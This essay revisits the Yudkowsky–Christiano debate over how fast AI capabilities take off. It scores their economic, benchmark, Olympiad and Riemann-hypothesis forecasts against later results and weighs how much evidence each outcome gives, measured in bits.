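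Parts of Christiano's description have come true. Google alone expects to make capital investments of $195–205 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald, though much of that is for serving customers rather than automating research. 后 (2026) reports in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, for the Chinese business news site Yicai, that the rising cost of memory chips has begun to affect consumer prices in some advanced economies. Research spending and AI revenue in the trillions would go well beyond this. Still, the spending boom is the clearest economic evidence for Christiano, who expected investment to increase rapidly, while Yudkowsky thought this would happen mainly if AI found a way to make huge profits that regulators could not block.

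Slow growth alongside this spending fits Yudkowsky's view that bureaucracy would keep most of the benefits of AI out of GDP. He accepted, though, that spending on that scale could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output. World output is more than $100 trillion, so even $740 billion is less than 1% of it. ABC News reports that the IMF says the AI boom is making up for some of the damage from high oil prices. So far the boom has done this by raising demand for chips, buildings and equipment. Yicai reports that the IMF thinks it is not yet clear whether AI will also make the economy more productive.

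Christiano doubted that regulation could hold AI back everywhere. He thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build the things AI could help produce, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and the contents of data centres. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries are remarkably consistent in making the same mistakes, such as refusing to open their borders. Of the items on Christiano's list, only data centres are obviously booming, and demand is concentrated in a few places. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment.

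High investment and ordinary growth could occur early in a slow takeoff, before AI has spread through the economy, or just before a fast one. As the chat ended, Yudkowsky wrote that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research, and that the system that ended the world might still be an odd prototype "off to one side of that". In a follow-up comment, he said he could also imagine the system coming from the middle of the boom, though he thought this a little less likely. The investment boom therefore counts against him only to the extent that he thought such a boom improbable.

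Christiano named some economic signs that would count against his view. One was AI that could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it remained small. Investment is now so large that this is almost impossible. The sign he considered clearest was AI that should be able to run a factory that builds other factories, but was unused or having only mild effects on the economy. Growth figures alone cannot show whether this sign has appeared. Growth of 3.1% is what Christiano would expect if AI in 2026 cannot yet run such a factory, but it supports Yudkowsky if AI can.

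## Proposed bets on sudden technical advances

In the same conversations, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for bets on technical progress. They wanted to know how often one clever idea produces more progress than steadily spending more on existing methods. Christiano expected such ideas to matter less as more researchers entered a field. Yudkowsky expected more such ideas, and guessed that general AI would take at least one more big insight and perhaps two to four.

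### A basket of benchmarks

Cotra suggested choosing a set of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and plotting the scores on each against model size. The bet would be on how many scores rose clearly above their trend lines within two or three years. As she understood Christiano, he expected a model ten times larger, built in the same way, to score close to the trend line. Yudkowsky thought new techniques would sometimes raise scores above the trend.

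Counting breaks across many benchmarks would have made the result less dependent on luck. Suppose there were 20 benchmarks, and Christiano gave each a 5% chance of breaking upwards while Yudkowsky gave each 15%. If the breaks were independent, Christiano would expect one and Yudkowsky three. The probability of three or more breaks would be about 8% on Christiano's figures and 60% on Yudkowsky's, so seeing that many would provide three bits of evidence for Yudkowsky. In practice the breaks would not be independent, because a technique as general as the transformer could raise many scores at once.

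Yudkowsky doubted that he and Christiano would ever give different probabilities for a trend breaking, because both would look up how often such trends had broken before and give roughly that figure. He imagined pointing to the shrinking time AI took to go from human to superhuman level at a task. Christiano would offer to bet that this trend would continue, and Yudkowsky would protest that it was his trend. He also expected benchmark scores to stay on trend because researchers tune their systems to the tests. He thought people's sense of how intelligent a system seems would be harder to fool, but also much harder to measure.

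Cotra then proposed looking for questions on which Yudkowsky would defer to superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and Christiano would bet against them. Christiano was willing, and Shulman pointed to a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, but nobody chose a question.

### Four times the compute

Christiano offered his own threshold. He said that the size of jump that surprised him was shrinking, and that in a few years he would be very surprised by a clever innovation that helped more than spending four times as much on compute (computing power). Yudkowsky thought he was extremely likely to win a bet on that. He asked whether the transformer would have met the threshold in 2017, when it was new.

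Christiano first guessed that it would not. He then checked the original paper, which compares the computation used to train different translation systems, and read its results as a gain of about 100 times for English to German and about 10 times for English to French. He admitted that this surprised him and was evidence against his view.

The size of the gain depends on which systems one compares. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) reports that its smaller transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system, a combination of several models, with about a twenty-third of the training compute, and the best earlier single model with about a sixth. Both reductions are more than fourfold but well below a hundredfold.

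Small teams, compared with the rest of their field, had produced both AlexNet and the transformer, but Christiano thought the transformer was the smaller jump and expected later jumps to be smaller still. He said it would count significantly against him if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, by a factor of ten in compute on translation the next year. A series of hundredfold gains by teams of ten to twenty people, as AI approached the power to transform the world, would be very far from what he expected.

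The two men also discussed how to measure such a gain. The cleanest method is to match an old result with a tenth of the compute, but companies seldom pay to reproduce old results. Yudkowsky doubted that developers of expensive models would release the figures, and OpenAI later did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4. He also warned that a new method might be only slightly better than the old one when first demonstrated, but be worth four or ten times the compute a couple of years later.

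### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a jump that Christiano's view ruled out. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames. MuZero, the DeepMind program it was based on, had trained on 200 million, so the gain could in principle have been up to 2,000-fold. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to current AI. He considered this kind of program the closest thing to general AI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

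But MuZero had apparently reached higher scores with its 200 million frames. With only 100,000 frames each, EfficientZero scored about 2.7 times as much as the previous best program by one average and 2.8 times by another. Yudkowsky pointed out that a ratio of scores means little, and that the useful question was how many frames the older method would need to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen extended a line on a graph in the paper and estimated that it would need about four times as many.

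Christiano found a fourfold gain unremarkable. He guessed that the best programs had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after that. Together with the latest gain, that made a 32-fold improvement over three years, or about 3.2-fold a year, so the latest gain was only slightly above average. He added that few people had worked on learning Atari games this quickly, that it had almost no economic value, and that EfficientZero mostly combined two existing methods. If DeepMind had made a serious attempt and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress, and its success would have counted against him.

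A friend at DeepMind told Beth Barnes, another participant, that the company had tried the main new technique before it was interested in learning from little data, and had then ignored the technique for a while. DeepMind also published similar results within days. Both facts supported Christiano's guess that the company had not cared much about this measure.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn his claim as soon as the fourfold estimate appeared. Yudkowsky answered that he had initially thought the gain was tenfold to a hundredfold, and agreed that fourfold over two years was the normal rate of software improvement. Three weeks later he conceded that Christiano had won a "Bayes point", a small amount of evidence in his favor.

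He also argued that one case could not settle much, because even jerky progress looks slow almost all the time. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a field a 10% chance of a tenfold jump in any year, and Christiano gives it 2%. A year without a jump is then 0.12 bits of evidence for Christiano's view, and a year with one is 2.3 bits for Yudkowsky's. It would take about 19 quiet years to cancel out one jump, or two quiet years in each of nine or ten fields. Tracking Cotra's basket would have counted quiet years as well as jumps across fields, whereas picking out exciting papers as they appear counts only the jumps.

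During the Atari dispute, Yudkowsky said that if large jumps could still happen in neglected areas, the last step to general AI might come from one of them. Christiano agreed that his view depended on that step not coming from a neglected area. He expected any line of research leading to AI that could transform the world to attract more work than language models did in 2021, and far more than fast learning of Atari games. A large AI application that came from a clever insight in a field with few researchers would therefore seriously challenge his view.

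Yudkowsky's account of the danger also fitted poorly with a threshold measured in compute. He was drafting a story in which the end of the world began with a published technique that looked like only a 20% improvement. Another laboratory then adapted it so that its own AI could keep learning as it ran, which had not worked before. A bet on gains of more than four times would not have counted the published technique.

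### Christiano's forecasts for 2024

During the same November conversation, Yudkowsky asked whether he would be able to hire an artist in 2024 who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine. Christiano's median forecast was that text translation would be about as good as that of a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought spoken translation would probably exist, but with longer delays and higher costs, and that it would not be built into ordinary video calls. He expected Google to lead with what he called a boring approach, a large language model with extra training on translation.

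Christiano forecast the technology well. OpenAI demonstrated spoken translation by a general-purpose model in May 2024, and Google began adding spoken translation to its video calls a year later. Christiano's prediction of who would provide it was less accurate, since general chatbots from several companies could translate well by then. Yudkowsky did not give a median of his own.

Christiano also gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of achieving full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo a 10% chance of operating in about half of big American cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a supervising driver, and Waymo was open to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Christiano had thought both results more likely than not, but Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for comparison.

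### The size of innovations since 2021

Better measurements of algorithmic progress appeared after the chats. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an innovation equivalent to using four times the compute would match 16 months of progress across the whole field. Epoch also estimated that the transformer was equivalent to using between 3 and 46 times the compute, a range that runs from below Christiano's threshold to far above it.

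*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the range is so wide. The researchers tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became, which explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in earlier research explained less than another tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grew as the models received more compute. Including this effect, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

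Whether a technique meets the four-times threshold therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured, which Christiano never specified. Suppose a technique is worth four times the compute in a small experiment, and its value doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. At a million times the scale, it would be worth 256 times the compute. The finding supports Yudkowsky's claim that one idea can matter more than dozens of others combined, and his warning that its first demonstration may look modest. It also fits Christiano's picture of a weak prototype that becomes important through years of investment, so it does less to separate the two views than the size of the number suggests.

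Reasoning models are a harder case for Christiano. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this kind of training improved results on some mathematics and science tests as much as roughly ten times the compute would. That gain is well above four times, and it came three years after Christiano's prediction, when language models were already a crowded field. He would probably have lost a bet settled by that estimate. He could fairly object that reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question. He could also object that no small team pulled far ahead, since a leading laboratory developed the method and competitors reproduced it within months.

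Progress on broader measures sped up at about the same time. The research group METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it, before AI fails at it more than half the time. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months in 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

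Either man might therefore have won a bet on Cotra's basket, depending on the closing date. A two-year bet would have ended in September 2023. By then OpenAI had reported that it could predict GPT-4's final training error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, the kind of regularity Christiano expected. A three-year bet would have ended in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, and the result might have depended on whether a model that spends more compute on each answer belongs on the same trend line as earlier models.

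### The Riemann hypothesis forecast

The clearest technical forecast concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture in pure mathematics that all the zeros of a certain function, except for a known set, lie on one line. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Yudkowsky brought up a machine proof in September 2021 while looking for an event that would make Christiano worry that Yudkowsky's view was right. Such a proof would be a spectacular achievement with little direct economic value. On Yudkowsky's view, an achievement like that could easily come before AI had much effect on growth. He thought it was also possible on Christiano's view, but was not part of the economic changes that Christiano expected to lead up to powerful AI.

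Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained 7% annual growth in world output. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure might be above 90%, which would have made the question quite informative. Yudkowsky said his figure was not that high. He was confident that large AI-driven growth would not come before the end of the world, but much less confident that anyone would get around to this particular proof. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if a relatively long time remained, and 40% if only about five years remained.

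When they resumed on 24 September, Christiano said a proof would not be that surprising. He placed formal mathematics around the middle of the range of useful things AI might do, or somewhat lower, because it resembled board games and people already had an approach that was working reasonably well. He added that 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his figure of one in three, and suggest that he would have given a higher number after more thought. Yudkowsky had asked whether the figure was Christiano's actual probability or an upper limit, but Christiano did not say.

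### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

In the summer of 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis still looked distant. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's language model, to attempt one. Claude failed, but it raised the known lower bound on the proportion of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. That August, Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

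By 19 October, AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported, and human experts had worked through the argument. The weaker version says that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, but not that they all lie on the critical line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that was made with Claude.

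In a statement quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. He says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude began to leave me in awe". For example, Claude proposed how long a chain of constructions the argument needed, and Alpöge counts tens of contributions as striking as that one. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, when he and Claude had a proof of a more general hypothesis.

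People therefore directed the work at the start and much less near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Quanta's reporter contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Whether Alpöge's proof was "automated" depends on how much guidance the word allows, and Christiano never defined it. The proof would most naturally count, since Claude supplied so much of the argument, but someone who had bet the other way would have had grounds to dispute that.

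Nobody could reasonably dispute that the Riemann Hypothesis had been proved. Alpöge released the argument as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the accepted statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof. Few of the other events that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed had such a good test for whether they had happened.

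### What the proof is worth as evidence

World output was growing by about 3% a year when Alpöge announced the proof, so the event to which Christiano had given a one-in-three chance happened. If Yudkowsky's figures are treated as probabilities for the same event, the likelihood ratio favours Yudkowsky by between 0.40/0.33 = 1.2 and 0.65/0.33 = 1.95, or between 0.26 and 0.96 bits of evidence. An onlooker who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability between 55% and 66%.

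The two events differed slightly, though, because Christiano asked for a proof before fast growth and Yudkowsky for a proof before the end of the world. Any proof that met Christiano's condition would also meet Yudkowsky's, but a proof that came after fast growth would meet only Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's probability for Christiano's event should therefore have been a little lower than the figures he gave. But the 40% was for a world with about five years left, and the proof came two months after those five years ended. The 65% seems closer to the right figure, which puts the evidence nearer to one bit than to a quarter of a bit.

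Christiano's second thoughts matter more. If he had raised his estimate to 50% after deciding that there was plenty of time for a proof, the result would favor Yudkowsky by 0.38 bits if Yudkowsky's estimate were 65%, but favor Christiano by 0.32 bits if it were 40%. Although a famous problem was solved, the result is such weak evidence about takeoff that a modest revision to an estimate could change whose view it favors.

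Other forecasters were much more surprised. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July, though some of those predictions were out of date. These forecasts don't support either man's position, because neither had given a date. The speed is relevant to whether progress comes in jumps. Over a year the progress looks like a jump, but over months it was a series of partial results from two competing companies. Christiano had said that he would be surprised if a clever new AI technique proved the hypothesis where the ordinary approach had failed. In his statement, Alpöge describes surprising new mathematics and credits much of it to a general-purpose language model.

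Yudkowsky reacted by calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the methods should work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. He also thought this success more telling than earlier ones, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long in advance, while the famous problems AI had already solved might have happened to be easy for it. One of those earlier successes came two months before, when OpenAI's model settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

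He was right that naming the problem beforehand removes the suspicion of hindsight. But in 2021 he had said that the hypothesis might prove "unfairly targetable" by techniques still far from general AI, and that he suspected a proof might have little to do with the AI that ended the world. The successful system was a general language model rather than a program built only for proving theorems, which weakens this earlier doubt but doesn't make his 40–65% a confident prediction.

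## The Mathematical Olympiad bet and how it was settled

Yudkowsky and Christiano gave probabilities for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without agreeing on what would count. But they agreed on terms for a much easier test, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold. Problems 3 and 6, the last in each session, are usually the hardest.

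### From 1% to 8%

In November 2021 Yudkowsky was looking for events that would fit his view better than Christiano's. He wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023, followed by an AI winning Olympiad gold in 2024. He suspected that existing theorem provers lacked a key idea, as Go programs had before AlphaGo. Christiano replied that he put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%.

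Another commenter mentioned that the Metaculus forecast for gold by 2025 was about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%, which he got by doubling the Metaculus figure. He said he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher to go.

Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 4%. He had no trend to extend, because few people had worked on theorem-proving and it had hardly any benchmarks. He relied mostly on his memory of the problems, having competed in 2008. He then considered how a very impressive theorem prover would have done on each exam from 2011 to 2020. He thought gold was unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and quite possible in 2011 and 2015. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% because he had forgotten how often four complete solutions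 are enough, and because an AI company could try again every year until it got an easy exam. He kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the most difficult problem.

Christiano doubled his estimate within days, without any news about AI. He later called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also suspected that wanting to be consistent with his first guess had kept the final figure too low.

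Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could reliably rule out an advance four years ahead. He thought two years was about the limit except in very clear cases, and asked whether Christiano would still be saying "not for 4 years" when the medal was closer than that. Christiano answered that it depended on the field, and that he could not see very far ahead in a field with so little investment and so little past progress to extrapolate. The medal was then three years and eight months away. Other forecasters had the same trouble. Their median forecast for an AI gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, according to figures reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

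### The terms

Early in 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many easier competition problems and two from the IMO. Christiano then recorded his and Yudkowsky's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could get gold, within the contest's time limits, at any IMO from 2022 to 2025.

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of "epistemic credit" for a win. He suggested that Yudkowsky publicly state a probability above 16% if he wanted more credit, so that Christiano would get correspondingly more if no AI won. Yudkowsky did not, and Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

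Yudkowsky and Christiano had borrowed most of the terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the Olympiad. The challenge also required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement could make the prediction fail even if the technology existed. Christiano said he did not care about the requirement either, so they dropped it.

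That choice probably decided the bet. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required only that some outsiders be able to run the AI. This is a much weaker condition than open source, but the market still closed as "no". If the two men had kept the original rule, Christiano would almost certainly have won, even though AI would have been just as good at mathematics.

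Christiano and Yudkowsky also left a difference over the deadline unresolved. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest, which in 2025 meant before mid-July. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", and suggested testing it on past IMO problems that the AI had not seen in training. An AI finished in November 2025 could have satisfied Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's.

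Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano tried to clear this up in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market that a reader had opened on Manifold for the bet. He said he would judge by whether an AI built before 15 July 2025 answered enough of that year's problems fully correctly. He would not love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory because of an attempt on the same problems later in the year, but he would not think it crazy. He would have given that looser version a probability of 10% instead of 8%, and would have gone much higher for a version that allowed any past paper at any time.

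He would also allow people to translate the problems into a formal language, provided that the translation would not have helped a human contestant. A company could run many attempts in parallel and let the AI choose the best by an automatic rule. It could not make a hundred full attempts and report whichever one won gold, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. If the company announced its result within a week, he would give it the benefit of the doubt.

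### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the first serious attempt, in which two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, so one more point would still not have won Yudkowsky the bet.

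On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points, the threshold for gold that year. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the company's statement. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the final scores.

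Google DeepMind announced its result two days later. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that their model also scored 35, solving the same five problems within the same time limit and working in ordinary language. They had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about the IMO. Christiano's rules did not forbid either.

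Google's result was safer to settle a bet on than OpenAI's, because the IMO's own coordinators graded it, while OpenAI had organised its own test. That week, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing results when companies had not disclosed their methods in advance. He pointed out that an average team of students could look like gold medallists if their leader gave them several days or submitted only the best of six attempts. The coordinators confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct but did not check the system that produced them, so anyone settling the bet had to trust Google about when it had finished the system and how long the system had run.

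Both announcements came within a week of 15 July, so the difference between "before the contest" and "by the end of 2025" did not matter. According to commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the market on the bet stood at about 85% earlier in the year and fell to around 40% just before OpenAI's announcement. It then jumped to 93%. Yudkowsky had said before the contest that he expected to work out the settlement with Christiano. Under the market's rules, it would close as "yes" if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It closed as "yes", and a comment under Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result.

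### Whether AI solved the hardest problem

Christiano needed a rule for choosing the hardest problem for his 4% forecast. He would have preferred to choose after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit in advance. He would use problem 6 by default, and problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). He expected machines to find combinatorics hardest because its problems often need an idea devised for that particular problem.

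The exception applied in 2024 because Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. The forecast therefore depended on Problem 3, which neither of DeepMind's programs solved, so Christiano did not lose it. AlphaProof did solve Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. DeepMind called it "the hardest problem" that year, which might suggest that Christiano lost this forecast too. Even if Problem 6 had counted, AlphaProof would have needed to solve it within the time limit.

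In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so problem 6 counted. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved it, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen in either year. He gets hardly any credit for this, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. If Yudkowsky had said 10%, the result would have favored Christiano by 0.09 bits.

Mowshowitz thought the outcome of the whole bet was not very clear-cut, since Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. Christiano was indeed more confident that AI would fail to solve that problem than that it would fail to win gold. But the result on gold was clear, and he had given gold a separate probability because he saw that an AI could win it without solving the hardest problem.

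The choice of problems in 2025 helped Yudkowsky. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 five of the six were rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from a national contest. Epoch AI concluded that the models had become more reliable but had not shown any new ability. With a second hard problem on the paper, both companies' models might have finished with four solutions and 28 points, which would not have been enough for gold in 2024.

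Christiano had expected an AI to win, if at all, in a lucky year, but he had pictured a different kind of luck, in which a traditional theorem prover got gold when the threshold was 28 or lower. He had also put the chance that a gold-winning AI would solve all six problems at only 20%, and guessed that Yudkowsky might put it at 50%. If Yudkowsky had accepted a side bet at 50%, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits from the result, about two-thirds of what he lost on the medal.

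### What the result was worth

The result was log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of evidence for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, that would have been log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits of evidence for Christiano. An onlooker who started at even odds would now favour Yudkowsky at 2:1, but would otherwise have favoured Christiano at only 1.1:1.

The likely yield was much smaller than one bit. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, an onlooker should have expected the bet to provide 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits in his favour. If Christiano's 8% was right, the expected yield was 0.04 bits in the other direction. The table compares the bet with two others they might have made:

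| Christiano and Yudkowsky | If AI wins gold | If it does not | Expected yield if Yudkowsky is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% (the actual bet) | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 0.13 bits to Christiano | 0.05 bits |
| 4% and 16% | 2 bits to Yudkowsky | 0.19 bits to Christiano | 0.16 bits |
| 33% and 67% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 1 bit to Christiano | 0.33 bits |

It would take about twenty independent bets like the actual one to expect a single bit of evidence, and more than 130 to expect odds of 100:1. Christiano recognized this during the original exchange, when he calculated that winning eight out of eight bets at 4% against 12% would only double his credibility relative to Yudkowsky's. The second row also shows that he would have lost two bits if looking through the old papers had not led him to change his 4% estimate.

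The bet's outcome may be worth less than one bit of evidence. Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky's opinion twice the weight of his. A reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano moved his own suggestion to a footnote and accepted that it would be reasonable not to change the weights much. He said the numbers came from a few hours of thought at most, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

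Other people's forecasts also make Yudkowsky's win look less distinctive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about the same event. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives probabilities of 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Christiano was about as surprised as the typical expert, and Yudkowsky's lead over the superforecasters, at 2.8 bits, was much larger than his lead over Christiano. But some people did better than Yudkowsky without needing his theory of takeoff. One reader of Christiano's post said 30%, on intuition, which scored 0.9 bits more than Yudkowsky's 16%. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet made at even odds in 2023.

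### What Christiano said he would learn

Christiano wrote down beforehand how a loss would change his mind, which was unusual in this debate. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, since gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than the steady scaling-up of machine learning does. He would take a loss as a sign that he had been too sure of his forecasts generally. These changes would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, as happened.

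Raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold means multiplying the odds by 2.3. Combined with his 8% for gold, this implies that he gave an AI gold medal about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be hard and about 6% if it was not, so even someone certain of a hard takeoff would have bet against the medal on these numbers. A failure should then have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff to about 28%.

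In the same post he explained why the bet had little bearing on his disagreements with Yudkowsky. He saw it mainly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It could not show whether trends are reliable, because theorem-proving had almost no trend. It could not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because this one had received little investment. It also could not show whether investors would invest heavily in economically important AI before takeoff, because proving theorems was not very important economically. He also thought he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods.

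These reasons are convincing, and they make his planned change of 20 percentage points look too large. If the medal could not test smooth progress or early investment, it is hard to see why it should more than double the odds of a hard takeoff. His change to the date for transformative AI is easier to defend, because it requires only that mathematics is difficult and that AI mastered it early. One commenter on the $500 bet, who had worked on both olympiad problems and research, thought the two kinds of work were not very far apart. The hardest research problems took people a hundred to a thousand times as long, but the commenter expected more computing power and suitable training data to close much of that gap. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after the two gold medals.

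How the companies won gold is some evidence about takeoff that Christiano could not have included in his list. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team had developed an idea few people believed in, and that the result surprised even many researchers at the company. That sounds like the kind of sudden insight Yudkowsky expected. But Google got the same score on the same problems with a somewhat different method, and a start-up called Harmonic solved the same five problems using proofs that a computer could check. By 2025 theorem-proving was a crowded field and no company was far ahead, which is closer to Christiano's picture.

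*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* later argued that a trend had pointed to the medal after all. It starts from METR's estimate that o3, an OpenAI model released about three months before the medal, could do tasks that take a person 20 minutes with 80% reliability. It assumes that laboratories are six months ahead of their public models, which gives nine months of progress in total, and that the length of task doubles every three months in mathematics. Three doublings make 160 minutes, well above the average of 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem. Someone replied that a calculation made after the event is easy to adjust until it works. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At four months, METR's approximate figure for recent progress, it is 95 minutes, just above the 90 needed. At seven months, METR's figure for the longer trend since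 2019, it is 49 minutes, and the same method would have predicted no gold medal.

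## Why so few bets were agreed

Yudkowsky and Christiano were exchanging probabilities by September 2021 but did not find the Olympiad question until November. They spent many hours on other proposals and agreed to none of them, although Christiano had offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky liked. *MIRI Conversations*, a later attempt to summarise the exchanges, attributes these failures to the participants talking past each other, which explains some of them but not all.

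### Extending the same lines

Yudkowsky thought that he and Christiano would forecast the next few years in the same way, by extending whatever trends they could find. Scott Alexander agreed, writing in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the worlds the two men expected "look the same until you are dead". He describes Christiano as expecting steady growth and Yudkowsky as expecting steady growth until everyone suddenly dies.

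Each man also thought that his own view was the ordinary one. In the September 2021 chat that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky complained that he and Christiano kept asking each other for bold predictions about the present-day world, and that both ended up disappointed. He thought betting would be easier if they could not look at the graphs. If they knew only the values for 2010 and 2011, for example, they would have to rely more on their theories. But he admitted that they already knew too much about the field.

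The Olympiad bet fits this explanation well, because theorem-proving had almost no trend for either man to extend.

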